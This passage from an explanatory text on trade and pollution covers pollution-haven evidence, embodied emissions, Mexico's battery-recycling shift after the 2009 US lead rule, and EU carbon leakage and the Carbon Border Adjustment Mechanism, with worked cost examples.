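| North buys $300 million of steel and sells $200 million | 700,000 tons | 100,000 tons |
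| North buys $200 million of steel and sells $200 million of software, which releases 0.1 ton per $1,000 | 580,000 tons | 180,000 tons |

Only the exchange of software for steel resembles a pollution haven, and even that could result from South having iron ore or North having programmers. When North's mills halve their emissions, the gap between its consumption and production emissions grows because its exports are cleaner. This happens in practice in Sweden and Switzerland, which generate most of their electricity from nuclear and hydro power. *The contribution of trade to production-Based carbon dioxide emissions* (Wu, Ma and Schröder, 2022) cites them as prime examples of countries that import more embodied emissions than they export.

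### How large the gaps are

In 2009, 29 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions came from making traded goods, according to Copeland and colleagues. Emissions from making rich countries' imports exceeded those from making their exports by about 0.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 1995 and 1.5 billion in 2008, or 2.5 and 5.5 percent of world emissions. Another study found that the increase in this gap since 1990 was larger than the cuts that rich countries had promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

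Rich countries' net imports of carbon dioxide grew by about 1 billion tons between 1995 and 2009, which made it reasonable to worry that these countries were meeting their targets only on paper. But over the same period, poorer countries, including China, increased their own emissions by about 6 billion tons, so most of that growth must have had other causes, such as production for buyers in those countries. OECD members' net imports of carbon dioxide from countries outside the OECD peaked in 2006 and then declined slightly.

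American imports embody much more carbon dioxide than American exports do, and the reverse is true for China. The European Union's balance between imported and exported emissions depends heavily on how the goods were made. Its members generally have low emissions per dollar of output, so their exports embody little carbon. When researchers recalculated emissions using world-average technology for every country, many European countries were net exporters of emissions, while the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia remained net importers.

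Darwili and Schröder (2025), in *Which countries have offshored carbon dioxide emissions in net terms?*, used OECD data to estimate net offshoring for 45 countries from 1995 to 2018. For each country, they replaced foreign emission rates and production methods with the country's own. The United States, Britain and India avoided more emissions by importing than they released by exporting. China did the opposite, but the difference was modest relative to its total emissions and close to zero by 2018.

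The two measures give opposite results for India. Its exports embody more carbon dioxide than its imports, so on consumption accounts it seems to pollute on behalf of other countries. But its own production is carbon-heavy, and making its imports at home would have released more carbon dioxide than making its exports did.

Darwili and Schröder found no robust relation between a country's income and its net offshoring. They also found that in many rich countries, emissions fell while the economy grew, even after adjusting for trade. Rich countries as a group therefore didn't cut their emissions by having other countries make their goods.

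Wu and colleagues separated the effect of the trade balance's size from that of the mix of goods in 43 countries between 2000 and 2014. The United States offshored emissions mostly because it ran a trade deficit, and China onshored them because it ran a surplus. The mix of goods played a negligible role in either country. In the example, this is the case where North buys $300 million of steel and sells $200 million, which can happen even if the rules are the same everywhere.

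These estimates hold demand and technology fixed, so they miss how trade raises incomes and spreads production methods. They also assume that a country could make everything it imports. That is unrealistic for small countries, so Darwili and Schröder left out those with fewer than 7.5 million people.

They also found that trade lowers world emissions, compared with a world in which countries make all their own goods. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts the opposite, because it says dirty industries move to the countries where production pollutes most per unit. But their measure includes trade deficits and wasn't designed to test the hypothesis, so the finding is only suggestive evidence against it.

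### Why both findings can be true

Rich countries' imports account for a growing amount of pollution abroad, yet studies of their trade find that they haven't cleaned up by importing dirty goods. Levinson (2023), in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, reconciles these findings. The mix of goods that rich countries import has shifted toward cleaner industries, but similar industries pollute more per dollar in poor countries. Even balanced trade in the same goods therefore causes more pollution in poor countries than in rich ones, and this gap widened as trade grew in both directions. For example, if a rich country and a poor country each double their steel sales to the other from $200 million to $400 million, the gap doubles as long as pollution per dollar stays the same.

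Levinson calls it debatable whether to describe this as outsourcing pollution. The description fits if buyers are responsible for the pollution from goods made for them, but it may not fit if the test is whether pollution in the poor country would fall if trade stopped, because factories there might make similar goods for local buyers.

He also concludes that the evidence doesn't show that regulation causes outsourcing. This seems to conflict with his work with Taylor, which found that higher compliance costs raised American net imports from Mexico and Canada. The two are consistent if regulation moved some production but other influences on trade were much larger. For instance, countries with weak courts and banks may attract dirty industry for the reasons Shapiro gives.

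Regulation may still explain why making the same goods causes more pollution in poor countries. If a government doesn't require scrubbers, its steel mills will probably release more soot, even if the mills are there because of cheap ore. Lax rules then make trade more harmful to people living near the mills, even though the rules didn't attract the mills.

### What each measure can show about havens

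| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Composition effect at home | Roughly how much of a clean-up could have come from losing dirty industries | Whether imports replaced those industries or buyers changed their tastes |
| Mix of imports at fixed emission rates | Whether dirty goods make up a growing share of imports | How dirty foreign factories are, or whether dirty imports grew more slowly than clean ones but still replaced local production |
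| Consumption emissions minus production emissions | How much a country's purchases pollute elsewhere, compared with what its exports pollute at home | Whether trade moved any production |
| Net offshoring | Whether trade lowers a country's own emissions | Whether the cause is regulation, a trade deficit or other differences between countries |

None of these measures isolates the effect of a change in environmental rules, so researchers also need studies like Levinson and Taylor's. The measures are also national totals, which can hide changes in small industries. If an industry that made half a percent of a country's manufactured goods moved abroad entirely to escape one rule, the totals might barely change, but people living near the new plants would notice the added pollution.

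## Mexico after the North American Free Trade Agreement

Before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in January 1994, critics predicted that polluting factories would move to Mexico. Economists have tested that prediction both before and after the agreement. In its first years, Mexican industry as a whole did not become more specialised in dirty goods. But fifteen years later, when the United States tightened a single rule, part of one small and very toxic industry moved to Mexico.

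### The border factories and the forecasts

Mexico began promoting maquiladoras in 1965. These factories, mostly near the US border, import parts free of Mexican duty, assemble them and export the finished goods. The United States charged duty on the goods it imported from them only on the value added in Mexico. By the early 1990s maquiladoras employed about half a million people, many of them assembling electronics, car parts and clothing.

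Border cities grew faster than their sewer systems. In 1990 the American Medical Association called the region "a virtual cesspool and breeding ground for infectious disease". A 1983 agreement between Mexico and the United States required maquiladoras to send hazardous waste back to the country that had supplied the materials, but officials kept poor records of whether they did. Much of the pollution came from rapid growth without public works, and would have occurred even if the factories had been clean. The hazardous waste problem was more directly due to weak enforcement.

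Environmental groups expected free trade to make both problems worse. They thought American firms would move south because Mexican officials seldom enforced rules that were fairly strict on paper. Some furniture makers had already left Los Angeles after southern California tightened its limits on solvent fumes, although those firms also wanted cheaper labour.

Labour unions and the presidential candidate Ross Perot, who warned of a "giant sucking sound" of jobs going south, were mainly worried about wages. If wages make up 20 percent of a factory's costs, and Mexican workers earn a fifth as much as American workers and are half as productive, moving to Mexico would cut the factory's costs by 12 percent. Running pollution controls cost the average American manufacturer less than 1 percent of its sales. Even a large loss of jobs would therefore be poor evidence that Mexico was a pollution haven.

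The Clinton administration negotiated a parallel agreement that obliged each government to provide high levels of environmental protection. The agreement also created a three-country body, the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which later investigated the trade in used batteries. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the administration hailed NAFTA in 1993 as the "greenest" trade agreement ever completed. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later dismissed the environmental provisions as "meaningless".

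### Grossman and Krueger's forecast

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger published their three-part assessment in 1991, while the governments were still negotiating the agreement. Copeland and colleagues credit it with launching much of the later research on trade and pollution.

Grossman and Krueger tested whether Mexico was already a pollution haven. For each industry, they looked at total American imports from Mexico, imports assembled there from parts that American firms had sent, and the value added by maquiladoras. They tested whether each was higher in industries where American firms spent more on pollution control, after accounting for tariffs and for how much labour, skill and capital the industry used. Pollution control costs explained almost none of the pattern. Mexico's advantage was in goods that needed a lot of unskilled labour.

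The second part used readings of sulphur dioxide and smoke from cities around the world. Both pollutants rose with national income in poor countries and fell with it in richer ones. The turn came at about $4,000 to $5,000 a person in 1985 dollars. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. Mexico's income was about $5,000 a person, so Grossman and Krueger thought further growth would bring pressure for cleaner air. As Kevin Gallagher recounts in *Economic Integration and the Environment in Mexico*, supporters of free trade relied on this curve in the debate, but it was weak support for a forecast. A pattern across many countries may not hold in any one of them, and smoke readings don't measure other kinds of pollution, such as buried solvents.

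The third part used an economic model's forecast of which industries would grow under the agreement to assess how much those industries polluted. Mexico would gain in farming and labour-intensive manufacturing, and lose in some industries that used more capital and polluted more. Reason's *The Environment* (1992), an article in a libertarian magazine, inferred that some of the dirtiest Mexican industries might move north, where they would have to be more careful about their emissions. The factor endowment hypothesis makes the same prediction.

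The critics and the two economists had therefore made opposite forecasts about the mix of goods Mexico would produce, which later data could settle.

### The first five years

The forecast for Mexico's mix of industries held up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's *NAFTA and the Environment* (2006) found that the agreement did not cause Mexico to specialise in dirtier industries between 1989 and 1999, despite the gap between Mexican and US environmental rules. Manufacturing in every region of Mexico shifted toward less polluting industries.

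The fear of more factories at the border was better founded, since manufacturing grew fastest there, although growth slowed in the crowded centre of the country and picked up in the less crowded interior. But most measures of air quality in the border region were improving before the agreement and kept improving afterward, with no significant break in the trend. Air monitors don't measure sewage or dumped waste, so these findings don't address every complaint about the maquiladoras.

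The agreement's effects are also hard to isolate. Mexico had begun opening its economy in the mid-1980s, so some of the change in its industry came before 1994. The peso then collapsed in December 1994, which made all Mexican exports cheaper. That shouldn't by itself shift the mix of exports toward dirtier goods, but it makes it hard to attribute the growth in border manufacturing to the agreement alone.

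*Trade liberalization and the environment* (Cherniwchan, 2017) estimates that NAFTA significantly reduced emissions of soot and sulphur dioxide from affected American plants. On average, trade liberalisation after NAFTA accounted for nearly two-thirds of the fall in these two pollutants from American manufacturing between 1994 and 1998.

This could happen in several ways, with different implications for Mexico. A plant that gains new customers may find it worthwhile to buy newer, cleaner equipment. A plant facing new competition may shrink or drop its dirtiest products. Or it may stop making a dirty component and buy it from Mexico, which would move some of the pollution there. Gamper-Rabindran's results make a large move of dirty industries unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller moves of this kind.

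Cherniwchan's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Shapiro and Walker's model, in which regulation explained most of the fall in American emissions from 1990 to 2008 and trade very little. The periods differ, and trade may have mattered more in the four years when tariffs on Mexican goods were falling than over the whole period. Shapiro and Walker may also have attributed some effects of trade to regulation, because their method can't always separate regulation from other causes.

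### The lead rule of 2009

In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Most of the American plants affected were smelters that recover lead from used car batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021), later published in a peer-reviewed journal, traces the effects of this change from air quality near American smelters to birthweights in Mexico.

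They first checked that the rule worked by comparing readings from air monitors within two miles of lead-emitting plants, in places that had exceeded the new limit and places that already met it. The rule cut lead in the first group by 0.242 micrograms from an average of 0.549, or 44 percent.

Plants could have achieved that by installing better filters, so Tanaka and colleagues looked at where the batteries went. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then rose fourfold between January 2009 and the end of 2014, with a statistical break in mid-2009. American output of recycled lead fell by 13 percent between 2007 and 2014, and only 10 of the 15 smelters operating in 2007 were still running at the end of that period.

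Mexican census records show the other side of the shift. Battery recycling has no industry code of its own, so the Mexican statistical agency had to match a list of smelters to its records. The table shows how much value added grew at those smelters and in other metal industries:

| | 2003 to 2008 | 2008 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery recyclers | +62.2% | +243.2% |
| Other metal industries, average | +77.5% | −2.2% |

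No monitors outside Mexico City systematically measured lead in the air, so Tanaka and colleagues used births instead. They compared mothers who lived within two miles of a smelter with mothers who lived two to four miles away, before and after 2009. In their preferred version, they compared only mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, which removes differences in care between hospitals.

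Across all hospitals, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the smelters, from 9.5 percent. The whole increase came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families outside the social security system. In those hospitals, the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8 percent, and average birthweight fell by 38.5 grams. Tanaka and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in private hospitals or other public ones.

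These effects are large compared with the increase of 0.2 points that a study of American factory openings found among mothers living within a mile. A larger effect is plausible because smelters release far more lead than most factories, and the mothers in Ministry of Health hospitals had less access to good care. The timing fits less well, since low birthweight rose sharply in 2009, when the extra batteries had only begun to arrive, and did not keep rising as exports quadrupled. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that public pressure on the smelters may partly explain why the effect later eased.

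### Whether the rule or the company moved the batteries

The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Hazardous Trade?* (2013) offers another explanation, attributing most of the growth in exports to the business plans of one company, Johnson Controls, which bought a smelter near Monterrey in 2004 and opened a second nearby in 2011. That year the two smelters took 74 percent of the batteries the United States sent to Mexico.

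The two explanations are compatible. Johnson Controls already owned the first smelter between 2005 and 2008, when exports were flat, so owning it was not enough to cause the surge. The rule gave the company a reason to use a route it already had. But the company also opened a smelter in South Carolina, the first new one in the United States in 20 years, so it could evidently meet the stricter standard at home. When a single firm makes most of the decisions, researchers can't fully separate its response to the rule from plans it would have carried out anyway.

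Tanaka and colleagues used Census Bureau trade data. The commission found that these data showed 12 percent fewer battery exports to Mexico in 2011 than the Environmental Protection Agency's did, probably because some exporters used the wrong customs code. Errors of that size can't explain a fourfold rise, but they make the exact figure less certain.

Even in this industry, most of the work stayed in the United States. The commission estimated that Mexico recycled between 12 and 18 percent of the lead in used American batteries in 2011. The change was much larger for Mexico, because those batteries made up 30 to 60 percent of all the batteries it recycled.

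### Why lead recycling could move

Tanaka and colleagues suggest that battery recycling is unusual in that pollution control is expensive and the goods are easy to transport. Ease of transport looks like the stronger part of that explanation. They cite an estimate that 14 American smelters would together have to spend $9.6 million a year to meet the new limit. Over about 1.1 million tons of lead, that is roughly $9 a ton, when lead sold for around $2,000 a ton. The cost fell unevenly, since a smelter that already met the limit paid nothing and an old one might have needed to enclose its whole site. Still, the average cost was less than half a percent of the price, and many factories pay at least that share without leaving.

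The cost of switching to another plant was probably more important. The existing steel mill in the earlier example didn't move mainly because of the price of new equipment. A battery company didn't need new equipment, because Mexican smelters already existed, and industry sources told the commission that many were running at half their permitted capacity or less. It could send trucks to a different smelter without closing its own, and could reverse the decision later.

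Shipping also added less to the cost than it would for steel. Batteries are about 60 percent lead, so a smelter needs roughly 1.7 tons of them to recover a ton of metal. Someone has to collect and haul them wherever the smelter is, so only the extra distance matters. For batteries from Texas, a smelter near Monterrey may be no farther away than an American one, but batteries from New England would have to travel much farther. This could explain why a small cost moved part of the trade and left most of it where it was.

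Recycled lead is also much the same whichever smelter it comes from, so a smelter is easier to replace than most dirty factories. Rema Hanna's 2010 study, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, found that the Clean Air Act increased American companies' foreign investment, but not disproportionately in the developing world.

The battery case is what Tanaka and colleagues call a pollution haven effect, so it doesn't confirm the critics' forecast about the effects of free trade itself, although open borders made the response easier. But it contradicts the World Bank's claim, in its 2020 *World Development Report*, that polluters had not fled to developing countries, and it fits Levinson and Taylor's finding that rising compliance costs increased American imports from Mexico in an earlier period.

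### Rules and trade since the shift

The gap between the two countries' rules went beyond their air standards. In 2013 the commission found that Mexico did not limit lead emissions from smelters' stacks or require smelters to control the dust that escapes from their buildings. The United States had tightened its own limits on smelters' emissions in 2012 and given existing plants until January 2014 to comply, which may have sent more batteries to Mexico in the later years of the study.

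Mexico's first emission rule for lead smelters took effect in January 2015, after reports and press coverage drew attention to the danger, but the United States continued to export used batteries to Mexico. Clarios, formerly Johnson Controls, sent 68 percent of those exports in 2021, according to OK International's *Improved Lead Battery Recycling*. The group, which campaigns against lead pollution, measured an average of 8,502 parts per million of lead in the soil outside the company's newer smelter near Monterrey, more than ten times the Mexican standard. Lead stays in soil for decades, so this measurement can't show how much the smelter released after the 2015 rule. *How Recycling is Done Matters*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that American regulations set no pollution limits for batteries recycled abroad.

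## Carbon leakage from the European Union and the carbon border charge

The tighter American lead limit sent used batteries to Mexico, but it still gave people near American smelters cleaner air. A carbon rule that sends a steel mill abroad brings no such benefit. The European Union has run this risk since 2005, when it began capping emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Under its Emissions Trading System, a plant must hand in one allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide it releases. Dwyer (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *Q&A*, reports that companies buy about 57 percent of the allowances at auction and get the rest free, mainly so that they won't move abroad.

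### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy causes, divided by the cut it achieves at home:

$$L = \frac{\text{rise in emissions abroad}}{\text{cut in emissions at home}}$$

If Europe's carbon price cuts European emissions by 100 million tons and raises emissions elsewhere by 14 million, the leakage rate is 14 percent and world emissions fall by 86 million tons. If the rate were above 100 percent, the policy would increase world emissions.

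Leakage can happen in three main ways. European mills can lose orders to foreign mills that don't pay for carbon, sometimes within months. Companies can build their next plant outside Europe, which takes years to show up. And if Europe burns less coal and gas, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. A charge on imported goods can't prevent this last kind, because it can occur even if Europe trades no steel or cement.

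The leakage rate can also be negative. If a carbon price leads European firms to develop cleaner processes, as the patent evidence suggests it does to some extent, foreign plants may adopt them too and emit less.

### What the carbon price costs a ton of steel

A mill that makes steel from iron ore releases roughly 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel. Allowances, which each cover one ton of carbon dioxide, sold at auction for an average of €82.32 in the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. A mill that had to buy all its allowances would therefore pay about €165 per ton of steel, a third of the 500 that a ton costs to make in the earlier example.

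Free allowances greatly reduce this cost. The EU sets them by a benchmark, the average emissions per ton of product at the cleanest tenth of plants. If the benchmark for steel were 1.5 tons, a mill that emits 2 tons for each ton of steel would get 1.5 allowances free and buy the other half allowance for €41.

The mill's managers still have a reason to make steel more cleanly, because every ton of carbon dioxide they avoid saves or earns them €82. But if making less steel means getting fewer free allowances, they have much less reason to cut output and let foreign mills take the orders. Free allowances can therefore limit leakage, but they also weaken customers' incentive to use less steel, because its price doesn't reflect the full cost of carbon.

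Making a ton of cement releases about 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide, so its full carbon cost would be about €49 per ton. That is a larger share of the price than for steel, because cement is cheap. Cement is also expensive to haul overland, which protects inland plants from imports more than those near a port.

### Forecasts and measurements

Economists first estimated leakage with models that simulate whole economies. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, report that such models' estimates of leakage from Kyoto Protocol commitments range from below zero to 100 percent, depending heavily on their assumptions. Studies of what happened under the European scheme have mostly found little or no leakage.

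Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for lost market share by testing whether the value of trade in manufactured goods, or the carbon dioxide embodied in it, changed more in sectors where the scheme cost more. They used four measures of stringency, examined both net trade and trade between pairs of countries, and found no evidence of leakage. Costs varied enough to allow such a test. In preliminary results reported in *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, they estimated the cost of embodied carbon at between 0.1 and 50 percent of a product's price.

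Dechezleprêtre and colleagues instead studied multinational companies, which can shift production cheaply because they already have plants in several countries. They used emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 for 1,122 companies, of which 261 had plants in the European emissions trading scheme. They compared these 261 with companies that operated in Europe but had no regulated plants. If regulated companies were moving emissions abroad, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen relative to the others. The study found no sign of this, and its estimates rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent within companies. Regulated companies cut emissions outside Europe as well as inside it. But the study can't detect a European company losing orders to a foreign rival, because the comparison doesn't include the rival's emissions.

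A low leakage rate would mean little if the scheme had not cut emissions within the EU. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues tested whether it had, using official records on French manufacturers. An early version of their study, as summarised by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that regulated firms cut their emissions by 8 to 12 percent between 2008 and 2012 compared with unregulated firms, with no fall in employment or value added. The version published in 2025 reports a cut of 14 to 16 percent and no evidence that firms outsourced their emissions. Another study, of firm records from France, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, found cuts of about 10 percent and no increase in imports of intermediate goods.

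The evidence on investment is less reassuring. The scheme led German companies to invest more abroad, but the effect was concentrated in a small group of companies that used less capital and were probably easier to relocate. Italian companies opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries and raised production in their existing ones, especially in industries that trade a lot.

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found the clearest sign of leakage, though they studied the Kyoto Protocol rather than the European scheme. Accepting binding emission limits reduced countries' exports by 14 percent and raised the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without such limits by 8 percent. The effects were strongest in metals, paper, and cement and similar products. Most rich countries ratified the protocol around 2002, soon after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), so some of the rise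 may reflect China's new access to their markets.

Comparisons of firms or sectors don't show that the whole-economy models were wrong, partly because they leave out the effect of cheaper fuel, which the models include. If Europe's policy lowers the price of coal for everyone, emissions abroad rise at regulated and unregulated companies alike, so comparing the two groups doesn't detect the increase.

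### Immobile industry, free allowances or low prices

During the years these studies cover, measured leakage was low, probably because heavy industry was hard to move, the carbon price was too low to matter, and free allowances spared firms from paying it.

Suppose an allowance costs €15, a price within the range of those years. The steel mill emits 2 tons for each ton of steel and gets 1.5 free allowances, so it pays €7.50 per ton of steel, the same as the scrubber costs in the earlier examples. A company wouldn't rebuild a mill abroad to save that. Dwyer reports that the carbon price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, passing €80. The data on multinationals end in 2014, and Colmer and colleagues' results cover only the scheme's first two phases, up to 2012, so both are weak evidence about the effects of a price of €80 with few free allowances.

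Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' model suggests that leakage may not rise steadily with the carbon price. A low price causes a little leakage. A higher price makes it worthwhile for companies to invest in cleaner technology, which they then also use in their foreign plants, so emissions abroad may fall. At a still higher price, so much production leaves Europe that the investment is no longer worthwhile, and leakage rises again. If this is right, even a well-measured leakage rate of zero at one price is weak evidence of the rate at another.

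A far larger share of industry received free allowances than seemed likely to leave the EU. Under the rules adopted for 2013 onward, a sector qualified if its carbon costs were high enough, if it traded enough with the rest of the world, or through a combination of the two. CE Delft (2021), a Dutch research consultancy, notes that 60 percent of sectors, accounting for 95 percent of emissions, had qualified by the end of 2009.

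Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and their co-authors tested how well free allowances matched the risk of relocation. They asked managers at nearly 800 manufacturers in six European countries how their firms would respond to future carbon prices, including whether they would shrink or leave. Regulated firms were more likely than others to say they might downsize by up to 10 percent. In *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), they concluded that the rules substantially overcompensated firms for the risk of leaving. Giving the same allowances to the firms most likely to respond to them would have cut expected job losses by more than half. In a companion paper, they found that the risk was closely related to an industry's carbon emissions but not to its overall trade, although most of the exemptions from paying for allowances went to industries that qualified through trade.

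Managers had a reason to exaggerate how likely their firms were to leave, since governments were giving allowances to firms that might relocate. Exaggeration would make this compensation look more justified than it was, so the incentive to exaggerate strengthens the finding of overcompensation.

This suggests that most industry would have stayed with fewer free allowances, though a few firms might have left. It doesn't show that all industry would stay without any. Some of the firms that gained may also have been slower to cut emissions. *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track?* (2026), from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, cites figures showing that power-sector emissions fell 22 percent between 2012 and 2018, while emissions from industries with free allowances fell 1 percent. Free allowances may be part of the reason, but power companies could also switch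 to subsidised wind and solar, while steel mills had no comparable substitute.

### How the border charge works

The EU is replacing free allowances in some industries with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers buy certificates at the price of European allowances, one for each ton of carbon dioxide released in making the goods, minus a deduction that matches the free allowances European producers still get. For a ton of steel, the number owed is

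$$e - s\,b$$

where $e$ is the emissions from making it, $b$ is the benchmark, and $s$ is the share of free allowances not yet phased out. Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that any carbon price actually paid abroad reduces the number further.

In 2026, $s$ is 97.5 percent. If a foreign mill releases 2.5 tons per ton of steel and the benchmark is 1.5, its importer owes 1.04 certificates per ton of steel, or about €85 at the third-quarter price. If the foreign mill releases 2 tons, as the European mill does, the importer owes €44, the same amount the European mill pays for its own allowances. For aluminium, *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase*, by the data company Shanghai Metals Market, puts the charge on unwrought Chinese metal at about €157 a ton if the importer uses the EU's default figures.

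Those defaults apply when importers don't have verified data from the plant. They differ by country and product. Most include a surcharge that rises from 10 percent in 2026 to 30 percent from 2028, according to *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* by ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets. The surcharge gives foreign producers a reason to measure what they emit. Companies that import less than 50 tons of covered goods a year are exempt. The Commission estimates that this exempts about 90 percent of importers but leaves about 99 percent of the emissions covered.

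The paying phase began on 1 January 2026, but no importer had paid by early December. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and importers must hand in certificates for 2026 by 30 September 2027 or pay a penalty of €100 a ton. So there are no results yet on how paying the charge affects trade.

### The phase-out of free allowances

Under the law as it stood in December 2026, free allowances in the industries covered by the charge end in 2034. In July the European Commission proposed extending them to 2038. *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk*, by the European steel trade body EUROMETAL, sets out both schedules. The last two columns below apply them to the example mill, with emissions fixed at 2 tons, the benchmark at 1.5 and the allowance price at €82.32, although the price and the benchmark will change in practice.

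| Year | Free share, existing law | Free share, July proposal | Carbon cost per ton of steel, existing law | Carbon cost per ton of steel, July proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% | €44 | €44 |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% | €54 | €52 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% | €101 | €92 |
| 2031 | 39% | 48% | €116 | €105 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% | €132 | €118 |
| 2034 | 0% | 15% | €165 | €146 |
| 2038 | 0% | 0% | €165 | €165 |

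In the earlier example, moving an existing mill abroad and shipping the steel home paid only if a rule cost more than 115 a ton. Without a border charge, the carbon cost would pass that level in 2031 under existing law and in 2032 under the proposal. With the charge, the move doesn't pay, because importers owe the same amount on steel from an equally dirty mill abroad when it enters Europe.

The Commission's review would also slow the decline of the overall emissions cap. Existing law cuts the cap by more than 4 percentage points a year, which would bring it to zero around 2039. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the cut would be 3.7 points a year from 2031 and 1.7 points from 2036. In return for free allowances after 2030, firms would have to invest an equal amount in cleaner production in Europe. Firms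 that moved production out of the EU would have to return allowances. The environmental group WWF estimates that the changes would allow an extra 2 billion tons of emissions, while the Commission says the changes still fit the EU's 2040 target.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament's industry committee had failed to agree on its position. *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*, in the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update, reported that the environment committee would vote on 7 December and ministers would meet on 11 December. Negotiators hoped for a final deal in early 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* reports that governments and Parliament provisionally agreed on a smaller change in November, setting aside about 121 million free allowances for energy-intensive industries between 2026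 and 2030.

### The gap for exports

The border charge protects European mills only in the European market. When a European mill sells steel in Egypt, it has paid for carbon and its foreign competitors may not have. As free allowances disappear, that disadvantage grows to €165 a ton in the example. Moving abroad to serve those customers is also easier to justify, because the steel doesn't have to be shipped back to Europe. The carbon cost then has to exceed only the €90 a ton for new equipment, which it does by 2030 on either schedule.

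Industry groups wanted the EU to refund the carbon cost of exported goods. IEEP argues that a refund might break WTO rules, and it would give exporters less reason to cut emissions. In December 2025 the Commission instead proposed a temporary fund, financed by a quarter of the revenue from the border charge, for firms still at risk of leakage. The fund would cover production in 2026 and 2027, and firms would have to invest in cutting emissions. IEEP points out that the money could also go to firms that export little, and that the text of the proposal never mentions exports.

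### Washing machines and tariffs

A charge on steel but not on things made of steel gives firms a reason to import the finished product instead. If a European radiator maker pays more for its steel and its foreign competitor doesn't, both radiator production and the steelmaking behind it may leave Europe.

On 1 December 2026, the Council of the EU and the Parliament reached a provisional deal to extend the charge to such goods from 2028. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that a product qualifies only if carbon makes up at least 5 percent of its cost, imports supply at least 10 percent of the EU market, and its production releases at least 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. The product list has 417 customs codes, and the value of imports covered would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. Both institutions still had to adopt the deal formally.

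Unlike a carbon border charge, ordinary tariffs tend to favor carbon-intensive goods. In *The Environmental Bias of Trade Policy* (2021), Joseph Shapiro found that most countries put lower tariffs and other trade barriers on dirty goods than on clean ones, measuring dirtiness by embodied carbon dioxide per dollar of output. Compared with equal treatment of all goods, this works like a subsidy to carbon dioxide in traded goods, worth several hundred billion dollars a year worldwide.

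Dirty goods, such as steel, face lower tariffs than clean goods mostly because they tend to be inputs for other industries. Carmakers lobby for cheap steel, while car buyers are too scattered to lobby for cheap cars. In Shapiro's model, setting the same tariffs on clean and dirty goods would lower world emissions and barely change world income. A government that worries about leakage could therefore start by removing this bias from its own tariffs. Europe's border charge partly corrects the bias, but only for the goods it covers and only when they are sold to Europe.

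### Clean steel for Europe

Foreign producers can reduce the border charge they owe without reducing their emissions. Suppose a country makes 100 million tons of steel a year, 10 million in clean mills that release 0.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and 90 million in dirty mills that release 2.5. It sells Europe 10 million tons, drawn from both kinds of mill in proportion to their output. Once the charge applies, it can send Europe only the clean steel and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. The emissions from making its exports to Europe fall from 23 million tons to 5 million, but its mills still release 230 million tons a year. With no free allowances left, the average charge falls from €189 to €41 per ton of steel. European mills that pay for all their emissions could still lose orders to the country's mills.

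Trade lawyers and officials call it resource shuffling when a company sends its cleanest steel to its strictest customer. The December deal gives the Commission more power to trace goods and act on documented cases, but a company can shuffle its steel this way without making any false statements.

Officials could prevent shuffling by charging every mill in a country the same default rate, and France pushed for wide use of default values to limit fraud. But a uniform rate gives mills no reason to cut their emissions. The EU lets producers report their actual emissions, which rewards clean mills but leaves room for shuffling. For iron and steel, the charge also initially excludes emissions from generating the electricity a mill uses, so a mill that melts scrap with coal-fired power can look cleaner than it is.

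### Objections abroad and carbon prices elsewhere

Poorer exporting countries object that the charge makes their firms pay Europe's carbon price, although international climate agreements expect less of poorer countries. Their mills often emit more carbon per ton of product, so they also pay more per ton. The money goes to the EU budget and member states, and none of it is set aside for climate projects abroad. The Commission rejected setting money aside for such projects, saying that the EU doesn't reserve revenue for particular purposes, but then proposed spending part of member states' share on European industry. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, according to IEEP, China tried to persuade the EU to drop the charge in return for stronger commitments to cut emissions, and Brazil proposed a new forum on climate and trade. Just after the paying phase began, IEEP forecast that the data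 would show only moderate effects on most other economies.

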